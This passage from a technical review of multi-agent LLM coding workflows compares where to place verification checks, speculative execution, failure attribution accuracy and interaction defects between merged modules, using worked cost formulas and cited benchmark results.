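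The faults in the experiment were lost and damaged messages, not bad reasoning, and some runs with correct answers counted as failures because the supporting evidence was missing. Still, among failed tasks where a message had arrived with part of its content missing, the workflow had continued with no immediate sign of trouble in 76.2% of cases. A short program that looks for the required fields at the hand-off should catch many of these.

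### Choosing the points during the run

A workflow can also decide where to check while it is running. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, studied a single coding agent. Here, a check means proposing several alternative next actions and having a model choose one. They first compared fixed choices of which steps to check, using the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified.

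| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The settings differed widely in cost but not in accuracy. The share of problems solved was 1.1 points higher with checks on the closeout steps than with no checks, but repeated unchecked runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and each checked setting ran only once. The experiment therefore shows that checking every step wasted money, but not which phase is best to check.

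Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to score each action the agent proposes. The agent considers alternatives only when the score is low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. This raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% and the cost rose by 13%. These costs exclude running the small model.

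More checking with a similar small model made results worse. On 202 problems where outcomes varied more, the agent solved 68.5% unaided, 72.3% when the checker stepped in at fewer than 1% of steps, and 67.2% when the checker chose the action at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the checker had learned from clearly different actions and struggled to rank the near-identical ones that a single agent proposes.

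A single agent has no parallel parts to merge, but an orchestrator could use the same approach to break the ties that Sherlock's rule leaves. It would give every module a quick score and send only the doubtful ones for a thorough check.

### Working ahead of a pending check

A merge has to wait for the slowest check on its parts. Sherlock reduces the wait through *speculative execution*, starting the later steps on the unchecked output while the check runs. It keeps their results if the check confirms the output. If the check changes the output, Sherlock *rolls back*, discarding the affected work and repeating it with the corrected output.

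Running ahead of a check is useful when the check rarely changes anything. In instruction, coding and mathematics tasks, most checkers left well over half of the outputs unchanged. In tool-use tasks, some left only 10–13% unchanged, so running ahead of them would mostly waste work.

Ro and colleagues allow a later step to run ahead only if it can finish before the check does. If the check leaves the output unchanged with probability *m*, the expected waste is

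(1 − *m*) × Σ (cost of running step *j* + cost of checking step *j*),

where the sum covers the steps that run ahead. Suppose a check on the currency converter takes 60 seconds and *m* is 0.8. The merge takes 40 seconds and costs 50 cents including its own check. Running ahead then wastes 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average and has an 80% chance of saving 40 seconds.

A merge is harder because it may depend on several checks at once. If all four modules are being checked independently, the early merge is usable only if no check changes anything, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. The expected waste rises to about 30 cents.

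Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for weighing time against waste. Fareed designed it for a bolder form of speculation, in which a step starts on a guess at an input that doesn't exist yet, but the same arithmetic works here. If *P* is the chance that the early work survives, its expected value is

*P* × value of the time saved − (1 − *P*) × cost of the wasted work.

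The system runs ahead if the expected value of doing so exceeds a threshold, which is zero for a user who cares only about speed. If 40 seconds are worth 40 cents, running ahead of one check has an expected value of 32 − 10 = 22 cents. With four pending checks, the value is about −13 cents, so the merge should wait. Running ahead of all four breaks even only when each check has about an 86% chance of leaving its module unchanged.

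Sherlock can sometimes keep the early work after a revision if the old and new outputs mean the same thing. For instructions and tool use, it measures how much the wording of the two outputs overlaps. For code and mathematics, none of the quick measures Ro and colleagues tried reliably identified equivalent answers, so Sherlock always rolls back after a change. Renaming a variable in the converter could therefore force a new merge.

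The next table shows the average time saved compared with running the same checks without working ahead.

| Benchmark | Reduction in time until every step has run | Reduction in time until every check has finished |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.9% | 48.7% |

A user who needs a checked result gets the smaller saving in the right-hand column. Both savings are averages, and some runs were still slow. At the 99th percentile of running times on OMEGA, both savings were only about 5%.

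Rollback can't undo everything. If a step emails the spending report before a check finds an error, repeating the step sends a second email. Fareed therefore allows a step to run ahead only if it has no outside effects, if repeating it leaves the same final state, or if the system can hold its effects back until the check passes. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that holds effects back for coding agents. It runs steps ahead in isolated copies of the files, validates the results, and publishes them in their original order. An orchestrator could merge unchecked modules in such a copy without exposing the real program to them.

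### Errors in teams that work in rounds

Sherlock's scores describe graphs that run once. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a team whose roles keep passing work to one another. Their equation is

*m*(*t* + 1) = *g* + *A* *m*(*t*).

The vector *m*(*t*) holds the share of each role's outputs that are defective in round *t*, and *g* holds the probability that each role introduces a new error. The matrix *A* describes how inherited errors survive. Its entry in row *k* and column *j* is (1 − *g*ₖ)(1 − ρₖ)*P*ₖⱼ, where *P*ₖⱼ is the probability that role *k* takes its input from role *j*, and ρₖ is the probability that a check on role *k*'s input catches an inherited error. An output is defective if the role introduces a new error, or if it introduces none but inherits one that the check missed.

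If (1 − *g*ₖ)(1 − ρₖ) is below 1 for every role, the shares of defective outputs settle at *m*\* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*g*. In a simple chain with no checks, where each step adds an error 10% of the time, 41% of outputs are defective after five steps and 93% after 25. The share settles at 36% if checks catch 20% of inherited errors, and at 16% if they catch 60%. Even perfect checks leave 10%, because each check examines a step's input and can't catch the error the step then adds.

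Consider a planner, a coder and an integrator. The coder writes a module from the plan, the integrator adds the module to the program, and the planner uses the new version to plan the next round. They introduce errors with probabilities 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. The team can afford one check per round, with a detection rate of 0.8. If it checks modules before integration, the shares settle where

- planner = 0.05 + 0.95 × integrator,
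- coder = 0.20 + 0.80 × planner, and
- integrator = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × coder.

The table gives the solution for this placement and for the two others.

| What the team checks | Defective plans | Defective modules | Defective programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program, before the next plan | 11.2% | 28.9% | 32.5% |
| The plan, before coding | 32.5% | 25.2% | 28.9% |
| The module, before integration | 15.6% | 32.5% | 11.2% |

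The equation gives each role's defect rate before anyone checks its output, so the last column appears to favour checking the module before integration. When the team checks the program instead, 32.5% of versions are defective as the integrator finishes them, but the check catches 80% of those, so a user who receives the program after the check gets a defective one only 6.5% of the time. If detection rates are equal, checking after integration protects that user better. Anyone who uses the program as soon as the integrator finishes it is better protected by a check before integration.

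Anand and Singh study which type of check to use when a testing tool may have become unreliable without anyone noticing. They do not optimise the placement of checks across roles, and nearly all of their evidence comes from simulations of their own equations. Each role in their model takes one input at a time, so the model can't represent a merge that needs four sound modules at once.

### Placing correctors among agents that exchange beliefs

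*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies a related placement problem. In its model, agents repeatedly move their beliefs toward their neighbours' beliefs, while a few *correctors* pull toward the truth. The designer places the correctors to minimise *coherence*, a measure of how far random disturbances push the beliefs from the truth. A greedy method, which adds one corrector at a time where it lowers coherence most, is mathematically guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction.

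The guarantee covers only this measure. Itkin gives a six-agent example in which the placement with the better coherence has the larger expected squared error under a constant disturbance. In another example, with three tightly connected groups of five agents, placing eight correctors by the greedy method lowered coherence from 9.1 to 2.3, and placing them at random lowered it to 2.5. Placing them at the agents with the most connections lowered it only to 2.9, so this method can do worse than random placement.

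In a sequel, *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026), Itkin lets stronger correctors cost more. The greedy method then picks the largest improvement per dollar, and a version of it that also tries many starting sets keeps the 63% guarantee. When every agent is connected to every other, many medium correctors are best if each extra dollar buys less strength than the one before, but a single strong one is best if strength rises steeply enough with price. In Itkin's tests of Qwen3 models, returns diminished for checking facts and mathematics but increased for tracing code.

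These agents debate a shared belief, whereas the nodes of a task graph hand over different pieces of work, and Itkin notes that Sherlock addresses a different setting. The guarantee also requires each added corrector to help less than it would have earlier, but checks on complementary parts help more as others are added. If four modules are each defective with probability 0.1, the program inherits no defects 65.6% of the time. Perfect checks with repair on one, two, three and four modules raise this to 72.9%, 81%, 90% and 100%, so the first check adds 7.3 points and the last adds 10. If the modules are equally reliable and cost the same to check, and the first check is worth its cost, the other three are too. Checking only a few points therefore makes sense when the nodes differ in reliability, in the harm their defects cause or in the cost of checking them, or when the budget can't cover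 them all.

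## What decides the matter: a worked cost comparison

The choice between checking every module and checking only the finished program depends largely on whether the orchestrator can tell which module was wrong after a final check fails. If it can't, it has to order every module again. The calculation below covers both cases, using invented figures for illustration.

### Three ways to reach a sound result

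Suppose a job has *n* parts. Each part costs *c* to make and is defective with probability *p*. The merge costs *m* and adds a defect with probability *q*. A part check costs *k* and a final check costs *K*. For now, both kinds of check are perfect. The orchestrator remakes whatever they reject until it passes, and each new attempt has the same chance of failure as the first.

The formulas assume that the parts fail independently, which would be false if the parts shared a faulty plan. They also count interaction defects toward *q*, so they assume that merging again can fix those defects.

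An item that fails with probability *p* needs 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. If the orchestrator checks every part and then the result, the expected cost is

*n*(*c* + *k*)/(1 − *p*) + (*m* + *K*)/(1 − *q*).

Every part is sound when the merge begins, so if the final check fails, the merge must be faulty, and the orchestrator repeats only that step.

With a final check alone and no tracing, each failure sends the whole job back to the start. An attempt succeeds only if all the parts and the merge are sound, so the expected cost is

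(*nc* + *m* + *K*) / [(1 − *p*)^*n* (1 − *q*)].

With perfect tracing, the final check also reveals which parts are defective. The orchestrator remakes only those, merges again and checks again. The expected cost is

*nc*/(1 − *p*) + (*m* + *K*)[*E* + 1/(1 − *q*) − 1],

where *E* is the expected number of rounds until the last part is sound. The terms after *E* count the rounds lost to faulty merges.

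*E* is the expected maximum of *n* geometric waiting times, a geometric waiting time being the number of attempts up to the first success. *On a Roll Again* (2025) studies the same quantity through a dice game, in which a player rolls several dice, removes the successful ones and rolls the rest again until none are left. All *n* parts are sound by round *t* with probability (1 − *p*^*t*)^*n*, so

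*E* = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*^*t*)^*n*], summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

For four parts with *p* = 0.1, this is 1 + 0.344 + 0.039 + 0.004 + …, or about 1.39 rounds.

Now let *c* = 10, *m* = 5, *k* = 2, *K* = 8 and *q* = 0.05. With four parts and *p* = 0.1, the three costs are

- 48/0.9 + 13/0.95 = 67.0 with part checks and a final check,
- 53/(0.656 × 0.95) = 85.0 with a final check and no tracing, and
- 40/0.9 + 13 × 1.44 = 63.2 with a final check and perfect tracing.

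| What the orchestrator does | 4 parts, *p* = 0.10 | 4 parts, *p* = 0.02 | 10 parts, *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every part and the result | 67.0 | 62.7 | 147.0 |
| Checks the result, remakes everything | 85.0 | 60.5 | 341.1 |
| Checks the result, remakes only defective parts | 63.2 | 55.5 | 134.6 |

Without tracing, at a 10% defect rate, part checks cut the cost by a fifth for four parts and by more than half for ten. At a 2% defect rate, they cost slightly more than they save for four parts. The break-even defect rate is about 3% for four parts and 1.3% for ten.

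Perfect tracing reverses the ranking. Checking only the result becomes the cheapest option in all three columns, including the ten-part job, where it was by far the most expensive without tracing.

### What a part check has to save

With perfect tracing, the orchestrator remakes the same number of parts whether or not it checks them before the merge. Part checks save only the extra rounds of merging and final checking that defective parts would cause. Subtracting one cost formula from the other shows that part checks pay if

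*nk*/(1 − *p*) < (*m* + *K*)(*E* − 1).

For four parts at *p* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 13 × 0.388 = 5.04 and the left-hand side is 4.44*k*, so a part check is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1.13. At the assumed price of 2, part checks become worthwhile only when about 20% of parts are defective.

With ten parts, the limit drops to 0.89 per check. There are 2.5 times as many checks, but expected extra rounds only about double, from 0.39 to 0.76, because one failed round exposes every defective part at once. A wider merge therefore weakens the case for part checks when tracing is perfect, but strengthens it when there is no tracing.

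An expensive merge has the opposite effect. If the final check were a long test run that cost 30 instead of 8, the limit for four parts would rise to about 3.05, and a part check that cost 2 would be worth doing.

The comparison also depends on how hard defects are to repair. In the formulas, a remade part has the same 90% chance of success as a new one. This is optimistic, since the agents that Feng and colleagues tested rarely fully repaired a failed stage. Suppose a remade part succeeds half the time. A defective part then needs two further attempts on average, and with tracing, each attempt may require another merge and another final check. The expected cost rises to 71.3 with part checks and 71.1 with perfect tracing, so the advantage of tracing almost disappears.

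### Checking the parts only after a failure

The orchestrator can also wait to check the parts until a final check fails, then use those part checks to trace the defect. It makes the parts, merges them and checks the result. If the result fails, it checks every part, remakes and rechecks the defective ones until they pass, and merges again.

For four parts at *p* = 0.1, the first round costs 53 and fails 37.7% of the time. The expected cost of the later work is

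- 0.377 × 8 = 3.0 for checking the four parts,
- 0.4 × 12/0.9 = 5.3 for remaking and rechecking the defective ones, and
- 0.377 × 13/0.95 = 5.2 for merging and checking the result again.

Waiting costs 66.5 in total, compared with 67.0 for checking the parts at the start. At a defect rate of 2%, the gap is much larger, 56.7 against 62.7, and waiting gives most of the benefit of perfect tracing without a tracer. With ten parts and a 10% defect rate, waiting costs slightly more, 148.9 against 147.0, because about two thirds of first attempts fail.

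In general, waiting is cheaper if

(1 − *p*)^*n* (1 − *q*) × *nk* > (*m* + *K*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

The left-hand side is the money saved on part checks in runs that pass immediately, and the right-hand side is the money spent on merging and checking parts that were already defective. A designer who doesn't know *p* can start by checking the merged result first, count the failures, and switch to checking the parts before merging if failures are frequent.

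This option takes longer when the first attempt fails. It also needs part checks that can detect the defect, so it doesn't help with interaction defects.

### Checks that miss defects or reject good work

Suppose each check catches only 80% of defects. Of 100 parts, 90 are sound and 10 are defective. The check rejects 8 of the defective parts, so 2 of the 92 it accepts are defective (2.2%). The probability that all four parts are sound is (90/92)⁴, or about 91.6%. The merge spoils 5% of results, which leaves 87% sound. With no final check, the user receives a defective result about 13% of the time.

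The next table compares this with other arrangements for four parts at *p* = 0.1. The orchestrator always starts again after a rejected result, because one or more parts may be faulty.

| Checks, each with an 80% detection rate | Expected cost | Defective results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 37.7% |
| Parts only | 57.2 | 13.0% |
| Result only | 75.9 | 10.8% |
| Parts and result | 72.7 | 2.9% |

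Without tracing, checking only the result costs more than checking both the parts and the result, and lets through almost four times as many defective results. The choice between checking only the parts and checking both depends on how much damage a defective result does. Adding the final check costs 15.6 and prevents about ten defective results per hundred, so it is worth adding if each defective result does more than about 154 units of damage, roughly three and a half times the cost of making the result once.

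The 2.9% figure assumes that the final check is at least as likely to catch defects that the part checks missed as it is to catch other defects. If the same model does both kinds of check, it may miss those defects again for the same reason.

A related rule covers the choice between a cheap checker and a better, dearer one. In the model of Anand and Singh, the extra cost is worthwhile if it is at most

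λ(1 − *g*)μ × (increase in detection rate).

Here λ is the loss from a defective output, μ is the probability that the input is defective, and *g* is the probability that the next step adds its own error. The factor 1 − *g* appears because catching an inherited defect saves nothing if the next step spoils the output anyway. With λ = 60, μ = 0.1 and *g* = 0.05, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% saves 60 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.86 units per check.

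Wrong rejections can also change the ranking. If the part checks caught every defect but rejected a fifth of sound parts, each part would need 1/(0.9 × 0.8) attempts on average. The expected cost with perfect final checks would rise from 67 to about 80, close to the 85 for remaking everything. VeriMAP's tests rejected correct work on about a fifth of programming tasks, so that rate is realistic for badly written tests.

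### How well tracing works

An orchestrator that can't rely on part checks has to find the source of a failure in the record of the run. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes it as a distinct and rapidly growing research area. Most studies try to identify the *decisive step*, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took it. The agent matters more for the cost comparison, because the orchestrator remakes the whole module no matter which line was wrong.

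Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The best accuracies at its release were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

Accuracy has since improved, especially on the step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step, using the model GLM-5.2. The same model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read the whole record and answered directly. In DeFA, the model first maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and sources, and checks for each one whether a correct action there would have prevented the failure.

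In one example, a team had to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The error became visible in the final answer, but DeFA correctly traced it to step 16.

Other methods come close. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) named the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the right step in 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though it also gave the model the correct answer to each task, which an orchestrator rarely has. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) withheld the correct answers and named the right agent in 66.8% of cases on average, ranging from 59% to 84% across five sets of runs.

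Tracing is also fairly cheap. CoLFA used about 10,700 tokens per failed run in tests with Claude, and BLADE's model calls for 1,228 runs cost an estimated $1.90 in total.

#### Planted errors are easier to trace

The highest scores come from runs in which researchers planted the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 such runs. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, so the faulty step and agent are known. Deng and colleagues correctly identified the step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs from this benchmark, and the agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs used for that measure.

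Guo and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, because two of their sets use the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One. They named the right agent in 84.0% of runs with injected errors, but in 58.6% of runs that failed without injected errors. They identified the exact step in 80.9% and 31.0% of those runs, respectively.

Injected errors may also leave traces that identify them. In *Who&When Pro*, the Magentic-One logs include a ledger of the orchestrator's instructions. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs, the only event that didn't match this ledger was the injected one. They removed the ledger before testing.

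Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small classifier on labelled failures, using the words and character sequences in each step. It found the injected step about 87% of the time even when they masked the content words and left out the task. Without that information, it could hardly have identified what went wrong, so it probably detected the form of an injected step. On two sets of natural failures, the full classifier found the exact step only 27% and 37% of the time.

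#### Long runs, several faults and disputed causes

Errors are harder to locate in long runs. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, this time without correct answers. CoLFA named the right agent in about 52% of cases and the exact step in 22–24%, depending on the model. None of the eight other methods they tested on LongRCA did better on the exact step, and the best of them at naming the agent was right in 54% of cases.

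A run can have more than one fault, although the task in most benchmarks is to identify a single culprit. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses Aegis-Bench, which has 24,843 injected errors in 9,533 failed runs, or 2.6 per run. When at least one part is defective, the four-part example has an average of 1.2 defective parts, and with ten parts the average is 1.5.

Sometimes there is no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step of 289 runs and disagreed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they started by writing code. A score of 70% against one person's labels may therefore understate how useful a tracer is. Such disagreement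 also means that "perfect tracing" is well defined only when each part has a clear requirement, as the currency converter does.

A tracer that can run the software has an advantage over one that only reads the record. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a model-based judge that executes code, runs tests and reads error logs in an isolated environment. On a software benchmark, its best version scored 0.833 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human annotators scored 0.929 with one another. AutoTriage sorts failures by cause, such as an agent's error or a defective task, rather than identifying which of four modules broke the program. Being able to run code helped some models more than others.

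There is less evidence that tracing leads to successful repairs. Luo and colleagues did not rerun any task after correcting the step that CoLFA blamed. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same procedure without the diagnoses. This result does not show how often remaking a part fixes the run in which it failed.

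*Dittany* (2026) chooses what to repair by comparing the results the task requires with those already accepted, rather than by finding who is to blame. It directs the repair at the conditions that are still unmet. Accepted results stay available as inputs, much like the sound parts in the cost formula with tracing.

### Where real tracing falls between the extremes

The two final-check formulas cover the cases where the orchestrator has no information about the cause of a failure and where it has complete information. To model a real tracer, which falls between these cases, suppose that the tracer identifies one part after each failed final check, and the orchestrator remakes that part before merging again. The tracer identifies a defective part with probability *a*.

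Such a round costs *c* + *m* + *K*, or 23. On average, it removes *a*(1 − *p*) defects. It also adds (1 − *a*)*p*, because remaking a sound part can spoil it. The net reduction is *a* − *p*, so clearing each initially defective part costs about 23/(*a* − *p*). The expected total is roughly

*nc* + (*m* + *K*)/(1 − *q*) + *np*(*c* + *m* + *K*)/(*a* − *p*).

This ignores the few runs in which the tracer blames a part for a faulty merge. The results for four parts at *p* = 0.1, with perfect detection, are as follows:

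| Accuracy in naming the culprit | Evidence for this accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None, a limiting case | 64 |
| 85% | Deng and colleagues, injected errors | 66 |
| 72% | Deng and colleagues, natural failures | 69 |
| 52% | Luo and colleagues, long runs | 76 |

The cost in the first row is slightly above the earlier 63 because this tracer identifies only one part at a time. Part checks with a final check cost 67, and remaking everything costs 85.

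At the best accuracy on natural failures, tracing saves about three quarters of what perfect tracing would save over remaking everything. On long runs, it saves about two fifths. Part checks are still cheaper than tracing in both cases at this defect rate, since a tracer has to be right about 80% of the time to match them, and this threshold is almost the same with ten parts. Tracing is cheaper than remaking everything if the tracer is right more than about 40% of the time with four parts, or 20% with ten.

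Tracing doesn't need to be nearly as accurate when subagents are reliable. At a defect rate of 2%, tracing costs between 56 and 58 at either 72% or 52% accuracy, compared with 63 for part checks at the start. Failures are so rare that an occasional wrong guess adds little to the cost.

Benchmark accuracy may not carry over to parallel modules. Duan and colleagues found that a randomly chosen step in *Who&When Pro* belongs to the right agent 41% of the time. If one of four modules is defective, a random choice among them is right only 25% of the time. But parallel modules may be easier to tell apart, because each leaves a separate output that a tracer can examine or test on its own, while agents in these benchmarks often take turns in one long conversation.

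The formula also assumes that each guess is independent of the earlier ones. A tracer that has blamed the wrong module may well blame it again, because the evidence has hardly changed. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by excluding any module it has just remade without affecting the failure.

Tracing can also narrow down which parts to check after a failure. In one of Duan and colleagues' sets of natural failures, the classifier's top three steps included the labelled error 78% of the time, about twice as often as its top choice alone. Suppose a tracer could do as well with ten modules, one of which is defective. Checking the three modules it ranks highest costs 6. If all three pass, checking the other seven costs another 14. The average cost is 6 + 0.22 × 14, or about 9, compared with 20 for checking all ten.

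## Defects that appear only when acceptable parts are combined

An interaction defect violates the assumption behind tracing, that some part is faulty. Every part meets its own requirements, so remaking one may change nothing. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, one agent speeds up a price service by keeping recently read prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear the stored copy too. Another agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. Each version passes its own tests, and the two merge without a textual conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the merged service can keep returning 100 because nothing has cleared the stored copy.

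A final check can find this fault by reading a price, running a bulk update and reading the price again. But neither agent has a reason to write that test, because neither knows about the other's change.

### How often they occur

The broadest observational evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who reviewed all 1,062 of their runs with subagents enabled. Two annotators independently labelled the coordination failures in each. They found 804 instances, spread over 650 runs. Four groups bear on how parts fit together:

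| What went wrong | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files at the same time | 213 | 26.5% |
| One agent disturbed the environment another was using | 54 | 6.7% |
| Related modules had no agreed interface | 5 | 0.6% |
| A hand-off lost information or buried it | 4 | 0.5% |

An *interface contract* states how other modules may call a module and what they get back. In one of the five runs without an interface contract, Kimi Code rebuilt python-fsutil, a library of file utilities, and gave the code and its tests to different subagents. The function for file permissions returned an integer, while its tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed different function signatures. The first integrated test run after the merge caught these mismatches, reporting nine failures, and the orchestrator then had to reconcile the code with the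 tests.

Hand-off problems are different. In one Claude Code run, the workflow put its findings into an 80,000-character brief. The subagent that received it repeated the investigation and never produced the required file.

Shared files caused far more trouble than missing contracts. In a Codex run, the main agent had already written and built some files when a subagent replaced them with versions that used a different module layout. Both versions may have been sound, but the mixture needed repair. Giving each subagent its own copy of the files prevents silent overwriting, although the orchestrator still has to merge the copies. It also protects the checks on individual parts. In one Claude Code run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data, and one of them went on testing with the other's data.

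The figure of five probably understates how often interfaces fail to match. In another 282 of the 804 instances, delegation used up the budget or subagents stopped before finishing, and a mismatch can't appear between modules that are never combined. Agents also repair many mismatches as they work. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, studied teams of coding agents that coordinate through ordinary messages. On the 104 library-building tasks of NL2Repo, they estimate that rework caused by incompatible decisions at module boundaries took 22.2% of the tokens. The estimate is rough because a language model labelled the agents' turns, but it suggests that interaction defects often lead to extra work rather than a broken final program.

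Tests on real software history suggest that changes that work alone rarely fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* takes pairs of finished changes to Django, a web framework, and has agents write the two changes separately, each starting from the same code. Only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs had any interaction failures, meaning tests that passed with either change alone but failed with both. But human reviewers had already accepted these changes into one project, and the selection removed pairs with textual conflicts. When the researchers instead changed the interface of a real Django helper function while an agent was writing code that used it, 105 of 108 runs failed after the merge. Because the researchers introduced these changes deliberately, the result doesn't show how often interfaces change without an agent seeing it.

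The Django study also shows how easily an orchestrator could mistake an ordinary defect for an interaction failure. The researchers first ran each change against only its own tests but ran the merged program against both sets, so a change that broke the other task's tests on its own looked like an interaction failure. Nearly all the apparent interaction failures disappeared once the researchers ran every version against the same tests and removed the agents' own edits to test files. When a test fails after the merge, an orchestrator should run it on each part alone, where possible, before concluding that the parts don't fit together.

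### More parts, more pairs

The rate is much higher when tasks overlap by design. In 652 tasks, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same code. The features were compatible, but most of the reference solutions edited the same lines. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent implementing both features. Some of these failures were textual conflicts, which show up during the merge.

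On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success would fall as parts were added even if they never interfered, but by less. If each feature failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

Pairs can explain the difference. Suppose each feature works with probability *s* and each pair of features is compatible with probability *t*, all independently. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the whole works with probability

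*s*^*n* × *t*^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The figures for two and three agents give *s* ≈ 0.885 and *t* ≈ 0.875. With these values, the formula predicts about 28% for four agents, close to the 30% that Khatua and colleagues measured. Three data points from 46 tasks can't establish the formula, but the formula shows why merging many parts is riskier than their own defect rates suggest. If 1% of pairs clash, four modules (six pairs) have a 94% chance of no clash, while ten modules (45 pairs) have a 64% chance.

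Most programs are better off than this, because many pairs of modules never interact. In the spending-report program, the module that reads the bank's files has little to do with the layout module. *Claim Plane* (2026) compares agents working in parallel with agents working one after the other, on pairs of CooperBench tasks labeled by whether they conflict. On conflicting pairs, the parallel agents passed 3 of 45 runs and the sequential agents passed 27. On pairs without a conflict, both arrangements passed 18 of 45. An orchestrator that knows which subtasks overlap can therefore run those in sequence and the rest in parallel.

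### Stating the interface in advance

Some interaction defects become ordinary part defects once the orchestrator writes down the interface, as with the requirement that the converter return whole dollars.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested the effect of sharing such facts early. Its benchmark, NP-Bench, merges the work of several agents and tests the result. In the main scenario, one agent renames an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent works from the old contract in its own copy of the code and writes a function that computes a total. The files merge without conflict, but the total breaks unless the second agent adapts.

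Muku compared three arrangements. In one, the agents knew nothing about each other. In another, the second agent got a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file. In the last, the second agent was told the exact change before it started and instructed to code for the new field, and the field's new name was merged first. The table shows how many merged programs worked.

| Model | No coordination | Vague warning | Exact change in advance |
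|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A stronger model couldn't make up for the missing fact, because the second agent had no way to learn it from its copy of the code. When two, four or eight agents depended on the renamed field, all of them also adapted if they were told the exact change in advance, and none did otherwise.

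Muku wrote the scenario by hand, already knowing the dependency, so these counts don't measure how often agents miss such changes in practice. The useful message also differed from the warning in timing and detail, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. On the altered Django helpers, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* likewise found that an accurate description of the other change rescued 89 of 108 runs. The researchers generated that description from a finished change, and agents working at the same time would not have one.

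In CooperBench, letting agents message each other reduced textual conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the parameter values their code should use. In 50 failed runs that the researchers read closely, the most common cause (42%) was that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. Agents not doing what they had promised accounted for another 32%.

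Those failures are a reason to check the contract as well as send it. In Xue and colleagues' system, an agent writes a contract that lists its module's functions, how to call them and what they return. The software that runs the agents creates placeholder modules from the contract so that other agents can start work at once. When the agent submits its module, a program compares the code with the contract, without running the code, and rejects any provable mismatch. If the contract changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

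With Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, at least one submission violated its contract in 54% of tasks. Adding contracts to a team that already shared its findings cut token use by 13.2%. Across five models and three benchmarks, the full system scored 8.5% higher than a team whose members worked in isolation until a manager merged and tested their code. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the contract check's contribution.

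Such a check takes little effort, but it compares form, not behaviour. If the contract only requires the converter to return an integer, a converter that returns cents passes. The check would also have missed the stale price, since both functions had the right names and arguments. To catch that fault, the contract would need a rule that every price update clears the stored copy, and someone would have to write a test for it.

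### Edits that help alone and hurt together

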